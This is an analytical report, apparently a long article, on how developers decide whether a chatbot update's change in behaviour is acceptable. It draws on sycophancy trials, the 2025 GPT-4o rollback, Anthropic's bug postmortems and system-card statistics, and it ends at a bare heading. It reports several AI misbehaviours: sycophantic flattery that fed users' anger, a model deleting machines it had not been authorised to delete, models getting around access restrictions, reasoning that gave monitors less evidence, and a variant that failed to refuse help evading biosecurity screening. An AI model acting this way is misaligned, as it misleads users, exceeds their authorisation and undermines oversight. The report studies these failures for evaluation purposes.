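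| Affirming or disapproving (Cheng and colleagues) | One conversation | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends, trust | – |
| Objective or baseline (Naveed and Fain) | Three discussions or two emails | Respect, satisfaction, trust | How often opinions changed, quality of writing |
| Baseline or strongly sycophantic (Naveed and Fain) | Three discussions or two emails | None of these | All of these |

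People's opinions of the chatbot changed most easily. Their judgments about a particular conflict changed a lot when the two chatbots took opposite sides. Their general wellbeing hardly changed, even after a month with very different chatbots. The choice of outcome can therefore matter more than the statistics when setting a threshold. A developer who cared only about average wellbeing over a month could accept almost any change in the range Kirk and colleagues tested, while one who cared about users' relationships would need a much stricter limit.

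An ordinary update would probably have effects too small for trials like these to detect. In Cheng and colleagues' tests of 11 models, the average model sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit conflicts where readers had judged the user to be in the wrong. The affirming chatbot in the live experiment was about as affirming as commercial models. If the disapproving one almost never took the user's side, the two differed by around 50 percentage points. Suppose an update raised the rate by 5 points and the effects shrank in proportion. People's sense of being in the right would then rise by 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. A trial would need about 4,000 people per version to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise, and about 24,000 per version to have the same chance of detecting the change in willingness to make amends.

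Trials of that size are feasible for a company with hundreds of millions of users, but not for most academic researchers, who have to exaggerate the disposition and infer the effect of a small change. That estimate is only as reliable as their assumption about how the effect varies with the strength of the disposition. Relationship-seeking is the only disposition these trials tested at more than a few strengths.

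### Vulnerable users and long use

Where these four research programs describe recruitment, the participants were mostly ordinary adults who take online surveys for money. Cheng and colleagues chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with weaker social networks or more trust in AI, which is somewhat reassuring. But we can learn little from such a comparison about teenagers or people in a mental health crisis, and a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would probably not occur in a trial of 2,000.

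Nobody knows the effects beyond four weeks. If the trends in Kirk and colleagues' trial continued in a straight line, relationship-seeking chatbots would lose the rest of their advantage in appeal after about 11 more sessions, while the difference in sadness would keep growing. Both trends could just as easily level off.

The researchers also fixed how often people talked to the chatbot and paid them for coming back. Outside a trial, users decide how often to talk to a chatbot, and they may spend more time with one they find more engaging. An update could therefore increase people's exposure to a disposition both by strengthening it in each conversation and by leading them to have more conversations. A trial with a fixed schedule measures only the first effect.

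## What happened when deployed models changed

When a company updates a deployed chatbot, the people who rely on it use it on their own schedule and have something real at stake. Records of these updates also show how long it takes anyone to notice a change. But an update rarely shifts a single disposition by a known amount, as a trial can, and most users never tell the company what they think of the update.

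### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Users complained of "cartoonish" flattery, VentureBeat reports. By Sunday the company had concluded the model wasn't behaving as it should. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

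The update combined several changes meant to improve the model's use of feedback and memory and to give it fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

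Before the launch, offline tests of the model's behavior generally looked good. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which tracks thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but no release test measured sycophancy. The company launched the model because it gave more weight to the users' positive signals than to the testers' impressions, a decision it now says was wrong.

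OpenAI had expected the update to be fairly subtle and hadn't announced it prominently, but people noticed within days, unlike most of the students who used a sycophantic chatbot to debug their programs. ChatGPT's regular users knew the old version well, and they could show one another striking examples. The change may also have been large, but OpenAI hasn't published a sycophancy score for the version it withdrew, so nobody outside the company can say how large a change produced this reaction.

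### Which threshold could have stopped it

Even the strictest limit on drops in user approval would not have blocked this update, because users in the A/B test liked it. A longer test might have helped, since warmer chatbots became less appealing over the four weeks of Kirk and colleagues' trial.

For this update, OpenAI needed a limit on sycophancy itself. By August 2025 it had a suitable test, on which the GPT-4o version then in use scored 0.145. Suppose for simplicity that this means 14.5% of replies were sycophantic, and that OpenAI had collected one reply from each of the old and new versions to each of 2,000 prompts. A rule against any measured rise of more than 3 points would then have blocked only about one in 300 updates that left sycophancy unchanged, and would have detected a true rise of 5 points about 95% of the time. Users noticed the change so quickly that it probably exceeded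 3 points, but this is a guess without the update's score.

The limit also has to apply to the finished model. Three changes that each raise a score by 2 points would pass a 3-point limit separately, but if their effects add up, the combined update raises the score by 6 points and fails.

OpenAI could instead have acted on what its testers said. It has since promised to treat deception, personality problems and similar issues as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measurement or a qualitative impression and A/B tests look good. This policy would probably have stopped the April update, but its value depends on how often testers find a good update "slightly off". A developer could measure its testers' false-alarm rate by occasionally giving them the current version under a new name.

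### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, after training it to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 model that replaced GPT-4o scored 0.052 on an offline sycophancy test, 64% lower than GPT-4o's 0.145. In early A/B tests on live conversations, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users.

The live figures are more relevant to what people experience, but OpenAI gives them only as percentage changes from an unpublished starting rate. A 69% fall would be 1.4 percentage points if the starting rate was 2% of replies, but more than 10 points if it was 15%. Without the starting rate, nobody can compare the result with a threshold set in percentage points. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the model may partly have learned to score well with the grader.

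GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on some tests of forbidden content. Two of the declines, on threatening hate speech and sexual exploitation, were statistically significant, but OpenAI decided they weren't important enough to delay the release. It noted that its o4-mini model scored about the same as GPT-5 on the hate speech test. Its researchers also read the replies behind the sexual exploitation result and judged the violations to be of low severity.

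Within hours of GPT-5's launch, users were complaining that it was cold and robotic, and one angry Reddit post about the loss of GPT-4o received 10,000 upvotes, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Within three days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-4o would return. The company had taken about as long to start withdrawing the sycophantic update in April.

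The protest was about more than GPT-5's personality. OpenAI had removed the older models from ChatGPT without warning. Some people lost a routine that had worked for them, and others suspected that ChatGPT's new system for choosing a model was giving them cheaper ones. An update that changed only the sycophancy score might have provoked far less anger.

### Blind comparisons of the two models

Blind tests remove the effect of the launch because people judge replies without knowing which model wrote them. Surge AI paid 490 evaluators to hold 850 conversations, in which both models answered, on topics such as venting and sensitive life advice. An anonymous developer built a website where anyone could vote on pairs of replies to the same prompts, and VentureBeat summarized the early results.

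| | Surge AI | Website |
|---|---|---|
| Who judged | Paid evaluators | Anyone who visited |
| Topics | Personal and casual conversation | From creative writing to technical problems |
| Form of the replies | As the models wrote them | Short and unformatted, by instruction |
| Result | 48% preferred GPT-4o, 43% GPT-5, 9% neither | Slight majority for GPT-5 among people who posted their results |

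Surge concludes that evaluators had a "clear preference" for GPT-4o. But if the conversations are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point gap runs from about −1 to 11 points, so chance could explain the gap. The gap corresponds to about 19 Elo points, or a tenth of a just noticeable difference.

Surge's evaluators reported at least minor problems with sycophancy in 9% of cases for GPT-4o and 2% for GPT-5. This 78% fall is close to OpenAI's figures from live use, which suggests that OpenAI's score tracks something people recognize. The evaluators also found GPT-4o less robotic than GPT-5. Some valued its warmth, while others preferred GPT-5's practical advice.

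Surge sells human evaluations and training data to AI developers, so it benefits if they believe that automatic tests miss what people care about. The company says it paid for the study itself and did not work with any AI lab on it. Its commercial interest gives it no obvious reason to favor either model, but this interest may have encouraged it to describe a weak result as a clear one.

The website's developer told both models to write briefly and without formatting because otherwise it was "too easy to see which one is which". This kept the vote blind but removed some of the differences that users had noticed. Neither comparison could reproduce the experience of losing a chatbot after months of use, which had upset many of the protesters.

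### Who protests, who votes and who stays silent

ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users at the time, so 10,000 upvotes came from at most one user in 70,000. People with strong feelings are much more likely to post, so the reaction to an update can look very different from the average opinion of it.

Suppose that of 100,000 users, 2,000 badly miss the old version, 50,000 slightly prefer the new one and the rest don't care. If 5% of those who miss the old version and 0.01% of those who prefer the new one post about it, there will be 100 complaints and five favorable posts. About 95% of the posts will oppose the update, even though most users who have a preference favor the new version.

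People who vote in an online test are a different group. They have to hear about the test and be curious enough to take it, and VentureBeat's tally, which doesn't give the number of votes, includes only those who then published their results. Surge's evaluators didn't volunteer because they liked either model, but they were doing a paid job and wrote prompts to bring out the models' personalities. Someone who mostly uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets might have had a different preference, or none.

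OpenAI could learn more about average users from its A/B tests, but the system card reports only how often the replies were sycophantic, not how people responded. Even complete usage data wouldn't show whether the majority who said nothing were content or hadn't noticed the change.

The effect on small groups of users matters as well as the average. In the invented example, 2% of users badly miss the old version, which for ChatGPT would have been 14 million people. One user described an older OpenAI model as their only friend. A small drop in average satisfaction would be a very poor description of what an update did to someone like that.

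OpenAI responded by promising to make GPT-5 warmer and adding four optional personalities, all of which it said met or exceeded its internal standard for reducing sycophancy. A developer can write the same compromise into a release rule by setting separate limits on sycophancy and loss of warmth, since a limit on sycophancy alone would let a model pass however cold it became.

### Misrouted requests at Anthropic in 2025

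Users noticed a decline in the quality of Claude's replies that Anthropic's tests had missed, even though the models hadn't changed. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces the decline to three bugs in the systems that run the models. From August 5, one bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for very long inputs, where replies were worse. A routine change to how Anthropic distributes traffic made the problem worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The other two bugs began on August 25 and 26, and one of them occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies.

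Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), the public incident page, describes the misrouting as affecting a small percentage of requests. Yet about 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during that period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. The two descriptions are compatible. If every message has a 0.8% chance of going astray, the chance that at least one of 44 messages does so is

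$$1-0.992^{44}\approx 30\%.$$

The bug affected users unevenly because a conversation that had reached the wrong server tended to stay there. Some people got a series of bad replies, while most got none. A limit on the share of affected requests would not distinguish this from the same number of bad replies spread evenly across users.

Anthropic's evaluations didn't capture what users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Rare faults also barely change an average score. Suppose a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, its average falls by 0.16 points, and a developer would need almost a million answers each from before and after the fault to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. If 16% are misrouted, the developer would need only about 2,600 from each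 period. A test that bypasses the faulty routing wouldn't find the problem however many answers it collected, which is why Anthropic now plans to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users.

Complaints began in early August, but at first Anthropic couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation late that month, as complaints became more frequent and persistent. Other faults may have obscured the pattern. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the company's head of reliability as saying that Anthropic already had capacity and reliability problems through much of July and August. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

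Anthropic deployed its fix for the misrouting on September 4 and publicly confirmed two of the bugs on September 9, five weeks after the first one began. It thanked users whose detailed reports had helped isolate the bugs.

### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code users complained again the following spring. In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the complaints to three separate changes.

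| Change | In effect | Anthropic's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | March 4 to April 7 | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter waits |
| Deletion of earlier reasoning after an hour's pause, repeated at every later turn because of a bug | March 26 to April 10 | No problem found before release |
| Instruction to keep replies short | April 16 to April 20 | No decline at first, then a 3% drop on one test |

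Unlike the 2025 postmortem, this one doesn't give the share of users or requests affected. Anthropic started looking into complaints in early March and published its explanation about seven weeks later, on April 23. At first, neither staff use of Claude Code nor the company's evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic took over a week to discover and confirm the deletion bug, partly because an unrelated change hid it in most of the sessions that staff ran.

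The reasoning change is the most useful of the three for setting a threshold, because Anthropic had measured the loss beforehand and accepted it in exchange for speed. The loss looked slight on its tests, but it mattered to at least some of the people who used Claude Code for work. Users soon reported that the tool felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to find and change, but most people kept the lower default. That is weak evidence that they didn't mind it, because people often leave a default alone without thinking about it. The company restored the higher setting after customers said they would rather start with more intelligence and choose speed for simple tasks.

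The instruction to keep replies short had passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the 3% drop only after it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. It then immediately withdrew the instruction. When a developer runs many tests, some will show a drop by chance, but this one appeared in both of the models tested. Deleting a sentence from a prompt also takes almost no effort, whereas a 3% drop might not justify abandoning a model that took months to train.

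Users could tell that their results had got worse but had no way to see why, and people disagreed about the cause even after Anthropic confirmed the decline. Anthropic denies that it ever degrades its models intentionally, but Fortune (2026) reported that many users still suspected it of rationing scarce computing power. The company acknowledged in a statement that demand had stretched its infrastructure.

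### How ChatGPT users look for sycophancy

Some users test for changes in a model's behavior rather than wait for them to become obvious. For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025. People described looking for stock praise at the start of replies, asking the same question with a different slant, and giving the same prompt to Claude or Gemini. One person proposed bad business ideas to ChatGPT as a test and found that it supported them all.

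Deliberate tests like these can detect a change in far fewer conversations than ordinary use, where detecting even a doubling of flattery can take hundreds. Suppose the old version praises a terrible business plan 40% of the time and the new one 80%. Twenty attempts with each version would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The user still needs access to both versions, and companies often remove the old one when they release an update.

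People who rely on memory may misdate a change in a model's behavior. One user recalled that the April release of GPT-4o had been objective and that versions after May became overly agreeable. According to OpenAI, the most sycophantic version appeared in late April and was gone within a week. The user may have meant the older version that OpenAI restored at the end of April, but a developer who took the comment literally would look for the problem in the wrong update.

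Noshin and colleagues estimate that 9.5% of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy and 10.0% positive ones. Some people who were isolated or dealing with trauma said they valued the validation. These percentages are rough because they come from matching words against lists, and the search terms included words as general as "conversation", "letter" and "press". The researchers also acknowledge that the forum's users are younger, more Western and more technically minded than most people. The posts are good evidence of how people look for sycophancy, but not of how many users notice it.

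About 8% of the discussion concerned custom instructions meant to make ChatGPT less sycophantic. Users who write such instructions change how much sycophancy they see, so a test of the default settings may not reflect their experience. The same instructions might also work better or worse after an update.

### Estimating the effect of quality without an experiment

Developers can also look for effects in usage records, which cover all users, including those who never comment. But a new model's launch usually coincides with advertising, press coverage and seasonal changes in demand, so the model may not be the reason people use the product more afterward. An A/B test would solve this problem, but companies are often reluctant to keep some users on an old version for long.

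John Tribbia of Google proposes a way around this. Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, compares people who use the same version for different tasks. A model may be better at programming than at creative writing, so programmers experience a higher quality than novelists do. Tribbia calculates the quality that user $i$ experiences in week $t$ as

$$Q_{it}=\sum_c w_{ic}\,q_{c,v(t)},$$

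where $w_{ic}$ is the share of the user's activity devoted to task $c$, and $q_{c,v(t)}$ is the rated quality of the current version on that task. The shares come from an earlier period and stay fixed, because people may do more of whatever a new version is good at. Subtracting the average for each version then removes anything that affects all its users equally, such as an advertising campaign.

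Suppose a version scores 4.41 for programming and 3.77 for creative writing. Someone who spends 80% of their time on programming and 20% on writing experiences an average quality of 4.28, while someone with the opposite habits experiences 3.90. If the programmer is more active than the writer after adjustment for subscription type and previous activity, the method attributes the remaining difference in activity to quality.

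Tribbia tested the method only on synthetic data, with 100,000 simulated users over 26 weeks and effects of known size. The correction in the table divides each estimate by 0.861, the estimated reliability of the task shares.

| Outcome | True effect | Estimate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days active | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| Risk of leaving | −0.60 | −0.82 | −0.95 |
| Length of sessions | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |

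The method estimated the effect on days active fairly accurately, while an analysis that ignored the differences between versions recovered only 63% of it. However, the correction made the estimates for the other two outcomes worse. Tribbia warns against applying it to every outcome, but with real data the true effect would be unknown, so nobody could tell which estimates it had made worse.

A bigger uncertainty is whether real users meet the method's main assumption. Programmers might become more active than novelists because their employers start to require AI tools, and the method would attribute that increase to the model's quality. A simulation can confirm that the calculation works when the assumption holds, but not that the assumption holds for a product's actual users. Tribbia acknowledges this risk and names real-world application as the next step.

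Adapting the method to sycophancy would be harder still. If an update makes a model more flattering by the same amount on every task, subtracting the version's average removes the increase. The developer would have to estimate flattery's effect on engagement from existing differences between tasks, then assume that a change of the same size caused by an update has the same effect. Engagement is also a questionable basis for a sycophancy threshold. OpenAI's A/B tests already tracked patterns of use, and the results gave the company no reason to stop the April update.

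## What developers and regulators now treat as a significant change

OpenAI's reports on its 2026 releases show roughly how large a decline the company accepts. On August 6, it began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card (safety report) for this update, compares both models with the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI calls two versions comparable on a test when it finds "no statistically significant difference" between them.

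### The August 2026 update

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so failures are far more common than in ordinary use. In three of the tests, an AI plays a user who tries to draw the model into unsafe replies over a long conversation. The score is the share of the model's messages that stay within OpenAI's policies, and the table gives the share that don't.

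| Unsafe replies | June version | GPT-5.6 Sol | Significant, according to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, simulated conversations | 3.3% | 9.9% | Yes |
| Emotional reliance, simulated conversations | 1.1% | 3.9% | No |
| Mental health, simulated conversations | 0.9% | 1.9% | No |
| Self-harm, last reply in a fixed conversation | 6.3% | 6.6% | No |
| Sexual content | 3.0% | 8.6% | Yes |
| Gore | 17.3% | 23.5% | Yes |
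| Extremism | 5.7% | 9.4% | No |

Sol's unsafe replies tripled in the simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI reported this decline in safety as significant but released the model anyway, because experiments with real users had shown no increase in undesirable replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance. It promised to keep monitoring these replies after the launch and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. OpenAI discusses only Sol here, but Luna's share of unsafe replies on the same test was nearly as high, at 8.9%.

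Live experiments are a sensible check if they are large enough. If one live reply in 10,000 were undesirable, an experiment would need about 80,000 replies per version, which ChatGPT could supply very quickly, to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling of that rate. Detecting a 10% increase would take more than 16 million replies per version. OpenAI doesn't give the size of its experiment or the rates it found, so outsiders can't tell how large an increase it rules out. The A/B test before the withdrawn GPT-4o update had also looked good, although it measured approval rather than safety.

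The earlier version used for comparison also affects whether 9.9% counts as a decline. The May version of GPT-5.5 Instant gave unsafe replies 14.8% of the time. The June update cut this to 3.3%, and the August update raised it to 9.9%, reversing more than half of the improvement. Comparing August with May would still show an improvement.

The unsafe share for emotional reliance rose by a factor of 3.5, to the highest level of the six versions in OpenAI's table. OpenAI didn't single this out, because it had not found the rise significant. At the usual 5% significance level, its verdicts on self-harm and emotional reliance are both correct if each test used about 110 to 240 independent replies per version. With 200 replies per version, the true unsafe share for emotional reliance would have to rise from 1.1% to about 6.4% for the test to have an 80% chance of flagging it. The threshold in use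 may therefore be close to a sixfold increase, though nobody seems to have set it deliberately.

The extremism test probably had 53 prompts, because all six versions scored 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which are 50, 49 and 48 out of 53. If so, the rise in unsafe replies from 5.7% to 9.4% is only two extra replies. It would be unreasonable to block a release over that, but a test this small could also miss a serious decline.

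The same phrase can cover a much larger change. On a test of how the models respond to teenagers about eating disorders, the share of safe responses rose from 63.5% to 80.8%, yet OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences on its tests for under-18s. If that applies to every category, the eating disorder test must have had fewer than about 50 independent conversations per version, and a 17-point fall would also have counted as "comparable". OpenAI may have worded this loosely, since it mentions gains in two other categories in the same passage.

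For the two other significant declines, OpenAI points to protections outside the model. An additional filter is supposed to stop graphic sexual content from reaching ChatGPT users, and users the company believes are under 18 get further limits on sexual content and gore. These protections are a good reason to tolerate some decline in the model itself, provided the filter works as well on the new model's replies as on the old one's. The card gives no figures for the model and filter together.

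### Permitted translations and ordinary traffic

An apparent decline can also come from the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that the share of replies marked unsafe on hate content rose from 5.7% to 13.2%. The company investigated and found that the rise came from requests to translate text containing hateful material. Its policies allow such translations, so the replies weren't violations. A rule that automatically blocked any release with a five-point rise would have stopped this one for no good reason.

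Developers should therefore read the failed replies before deciding, and examine surprisingly good results too. If they investigate only declines, they will correct only the errors that make a new model look worse, and the remaining errors will make it look better than it is.

GPT-5.5 gave unsafe replies to 7.5% of extremism prompts, while three earlier models gave none. OpenAI says most of the declines in the table weren't significant but doesn't list the exceptions. If this was the same 53-prompt test, GPT-5.5 failed four prompts, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 12% of the time.

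OpenAI also estimates how often violations would occur in ordinary use. It takes past ChatGPT conversations, has the new model write the last reply again, and uses an automatic grader to count violations. For harassment, it estimated a violation in 0.056% of GPT-5.5's conversation turns, about one in 1,800. On the difficult test for the same category, more than one reply in six was unsafe. A five-point change on the difficult test therefore doesn't imply a five-point change in what users see.

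These estimates leave out the filters around the model, so the real rates should be lower. OpenAI called the method experimental in April and acknowledged that some estimates had significant biases. By July it had validated the method more thoroughly. When it simulated GPT-5.5 on GPT-5.5's own traffic, the estimated rates of forbidden content typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.2, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026).

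According to the July card, OpenAI used Fisher's exact test, which compares two proportions, at a significance level of 0.1, with no correction for multiple comparisons. If none of ten categories had really changed, this rule would still flag about one by chance. That is reasonable for prompting a closer look, but it would be a poor basis for blocking releases automatically.

The test flagged a 40% rise in forbidden sexual content, from 0.05% to 0.07% of turns. OpenAI judged that the absolute rate was still low, the model met its "safety bar" and the overall risk had not materially changed. OpenAI doesn't say where that bar is. The increase is about 200,000 more violations per billion turns, before any filtering. Whether that is acceptable depends on how bad a typical violation is, which the rate doesn't measure.

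In OpenAI's tests, a rise of 0.02 percentage points was statistically significant in July, but a rise of 2.8 points in August was not. For the July rise to be significant, OpenAI must have simulated roughly 80,000 turns per model. In both months, the company explained its significant results but based the decision to release on other grounds, such as a low absolute rate, a further safeguard or reassuring live data. It had treated GPT-5's significant declines in the same way a year earlier.

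### Counting serious actions

For models that carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI also considers how serious each failure is. An AI monitor grades the severity of actions from 0 to 4, where 3 means that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate the action and would strongly object to it. Like a minimal important difference, this standard is based on what the people affected would think.

In one example, a user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped their active processes and may have destroyed unsaved work. OpenAI found that when its staff used Sol for programming, the model took severity 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5. The company released Sol because such actions were still rare, and advised people to supervise it, particularly on long tasks.

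OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), from September, reports that Astra, the next major model, did better than Sol on 54,218 programming tasks. Sol received 73 flags at severity 3 or above (0.135% of tasks) and Astra received 34 (0.063%). Sol's rate is about 13 times the 0.01% that OpenAI gave in April for severity 3 actions by GPT-5.5, but this doesn't establish that Sol was 13 times worse, because OpenAI had since adjusted the severity levels and increased the number of tracked categories from six to 11. Readers can't add up the declines across several releases when the measure changes this often.

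Reasoning models write out their thoughts before they act, and monitors read those thoughts for signs of misbehavior. Astra's reasoning gave monitors less evidence than Sol's did, a decline that OpenAI takes very seriously. Astra was also much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which could make it easier for a model to hide what it is doing. When users told the models to reason in a particular form, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra complied in 60.9% of its medium-length reasoning and Sol in 16.1%.

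OpenAI released Astra despite some loss of monitoring because its tests showed that the model was more likely than Sol to respect safety restrictions. It promised not to accept further loss "beyond a limit" without new ways to show that its models are well behaved, but it hasn't said what the limit is.

The same card introduces "blocking" alignment evaluations, a release gate that a model must pass before OpenAI's staff can use it widely, but it doesn't give a pass mark. A month later, OpenAI released *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) with another system card. According to 鲍's Chinese news report, *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, the company judged that both models met its alignment standard because they had outperformed their GPT-5.6 counterparts.

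Under this kind of standard, the required score depends on how bad the previous model was. One test measured how often models got around a restriction, such as an access error. 鲍 reports that the rate fell from 34% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for GPT-6 Sol. This is an improvement, but it is hard to believe that anyone setting an acceptable rate from scratch would have chosen 28%.

Outside testers can also get a decline in refusals corrected before release. SecureBio, which assesses biological risks, tested GPT-6.2 Astra in the weeks before its launch on November 17. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an early variant that, with its outer filters switched off, rarely refused requests on a test about evading biological screening, whereas earlier models had refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every request.

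Variants with the full set of safeguards had refused these requests all along, so ordinary users would probably not have noticed the problem. OpenAI repaired the model even though the filters were working, whereas in August it had used an outer filter as a reason to accept a decline on sexual content. The difference makes sense if the company tolerates less risk where a single failure could be catastrophic, but it means that the same drop in points could not serve as the threshold for both.

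### Capability thresholds based on experts

OpenAI publishes numerical thresholds for dangerous capabilities. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, it set the threshold at 31%, rounded from the 30.8% that a virologist at the 78th percentile scored. Thirty-six virologists averaged 22.1% on the questions. OpenAI set two other thresholds at the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. These are 54% for correcting published laboratory procedures, based on the scores of 19 scientists, and 36.4% for correcting unpublished ones, based on the scores of 12.

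These thresholds have a concrete reference point, since people can understand what it means to match a good virologist. Because there were so few experts, the thresholds are imprecise, and OpenAI treats them as indicative. Sol exceeded three of the four thresholds for the "High" level of biological capability, so the company kept the safeguards for that level in place. Crossing a threshold here leads to more safeguards but doesn't by itself prevent a release.

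The threshold for the next level, "Critical", has weaker support. A model would have to succeed on 30% of a set of protein-binding problems, a figure based on a survey of 20 experts and the judgment of OpenAI's own specialists. Sol succeeded on 5.3%.

A similar approach seems possible for dispositions. Trained crisis counselors could answer the same simulated conversations about self-harm, and a developer could compare the model's rate of unsafe replies with theirs. This would show how the 9.9% compares with trained human performance, which a comparison with last month's model alone cannot show.

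The August card also shows when OpenAI considers a model unchanged enough to skip a test. OpenAI didn't repeat its evaluations of whether Sol could improve AI systems, because Sol performed similarly to the July version on several general tests. OpenAI doesn't say how similar the results had to be.

### An automated gate with published thresholds

*Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) describes a release rule whose numbers are all public. The rule applies to a marketing assistant, then still in internal development, that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each new build answered a set of test questions, and the rule checked five measures.

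| Measure | Target | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without problems | At least 80% | 12 to 15 points below the usual result |
| Context kept across a conversation | At least 90% | Users nearly always notice when it is lost |
| Response time, 95th percentile | Under 15 seconds | Internal testers gave up on slower replies |
| Safety tests passed | At least 95% | Almost no tolerance for failures |
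| Sources cited where required | At least 80% | Users expect sources for four claims in five |

A build that met every target went ahead, and one that fell below 70% of any target was rejected. Any other build would wait for engineers to review it. Over four weeks and 38 runs, the gate passed 36 builds, rejected two and held none for review. Both rejections came in the first two runs, when the assistant cited sources in only 50% of the cases that required them, below the 56% cut-off.

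The targets have quite different justifications. The target for completed tasks is distribution-based, because it is the usual score minus a margin. The response time target is anchored to the point at which people stopped waiting, though Maiorano doesn't report how many testers gave up. The target for sources is justified by what users expect, but it was also set below the 88% to 95% that the assistant normally achieved.

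There is much less evidence for the 70% cut-off. Maiorano says it separates a broken system from a merely disappointing one, and supports this by showing that the gate would have passed both rejected builds if it had ignored sources. That result shows checking sources was useful, but it doesn't support 70% in particular. The two rejected builds reached 62.5% of the target for sources, and every other build met all five targets, so any cut-off between 63% and 100% would have led to the same decisions.

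Applying one percentage to every target also has odd results. 70% of the 95% safety target is 66.5%, so a build that failed almost a third of its safety tests would get a review instead of an immediate rejection.

Two people who weren't involved in the work then judged 60 of the assistant's replies without seeing the gate's verdicts. They agreed with each other on 83% of the replies, but one agreed with the gate on only 67% and the other on 63%. For one of them, this was no better than chance, given how often that person and the gate each approved replies. They disagreed with the gate partly because it had failed 16 of the replies for slowness, which they couldn't see from the text. But even a gate with strict numerical limits can miss problems that users would care about. An AI judge rejected nine of the 40 replies that this gate had accepted, for faults such as invented product features.

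### Legal and company rules on changed models

In the United States, a change to a medical device usually needs a new regulatory review if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Because AI software changes often, the FDA's December 2024 guidance allows a manufacturer to submit a "predetermined change control plan" in advance. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and which results are acceptable. If an update stays within the plan and meets its acceptance criteria, the manufacturer can release it without a new submission.

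The guidance sets no general limit on the size of an acceptable change. The manufacturer proposes criteria for each device, and the FDA reviews them. A company with software that detects skin cancer might propose that an update may miss at most one extra cancer in 100, and would have to justify that number before knowing how the update performed. None of the OpenAI cards sets a comparable limit for its self-harm test, but the guidance covers medical devices, and a general chatbot is not usually one.

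The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers lighter duties for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model that has been through a full assessment. For example, they can do without independent outside evaluators. To qualify, the developer must foresee no materially different risks, know of no difference that would raise the risk, and find that the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. The code does not quantify "negligible". It also focuses on very large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons, so a modest rise in flattery would hardly count.

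The European Commission's guidelines from the same month do set a numerical threshold, but it determines when a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider. This happens if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The threshold is easy to check but has little to do with behavior, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change a model's manner completely.

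AI companies have used similar triggers for their own safety tests. In the October 2024 version of its safety policy, Anthropic required a full new assessment once a model had four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed, or had accumulated six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed for new tests at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised their frameworks. These triggers were designed to catch dangerous new abilities, and an update that made a model much more flattering in a few weeks would probably not have met any of them.

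## Setting the threshold for a regression test and a release decision

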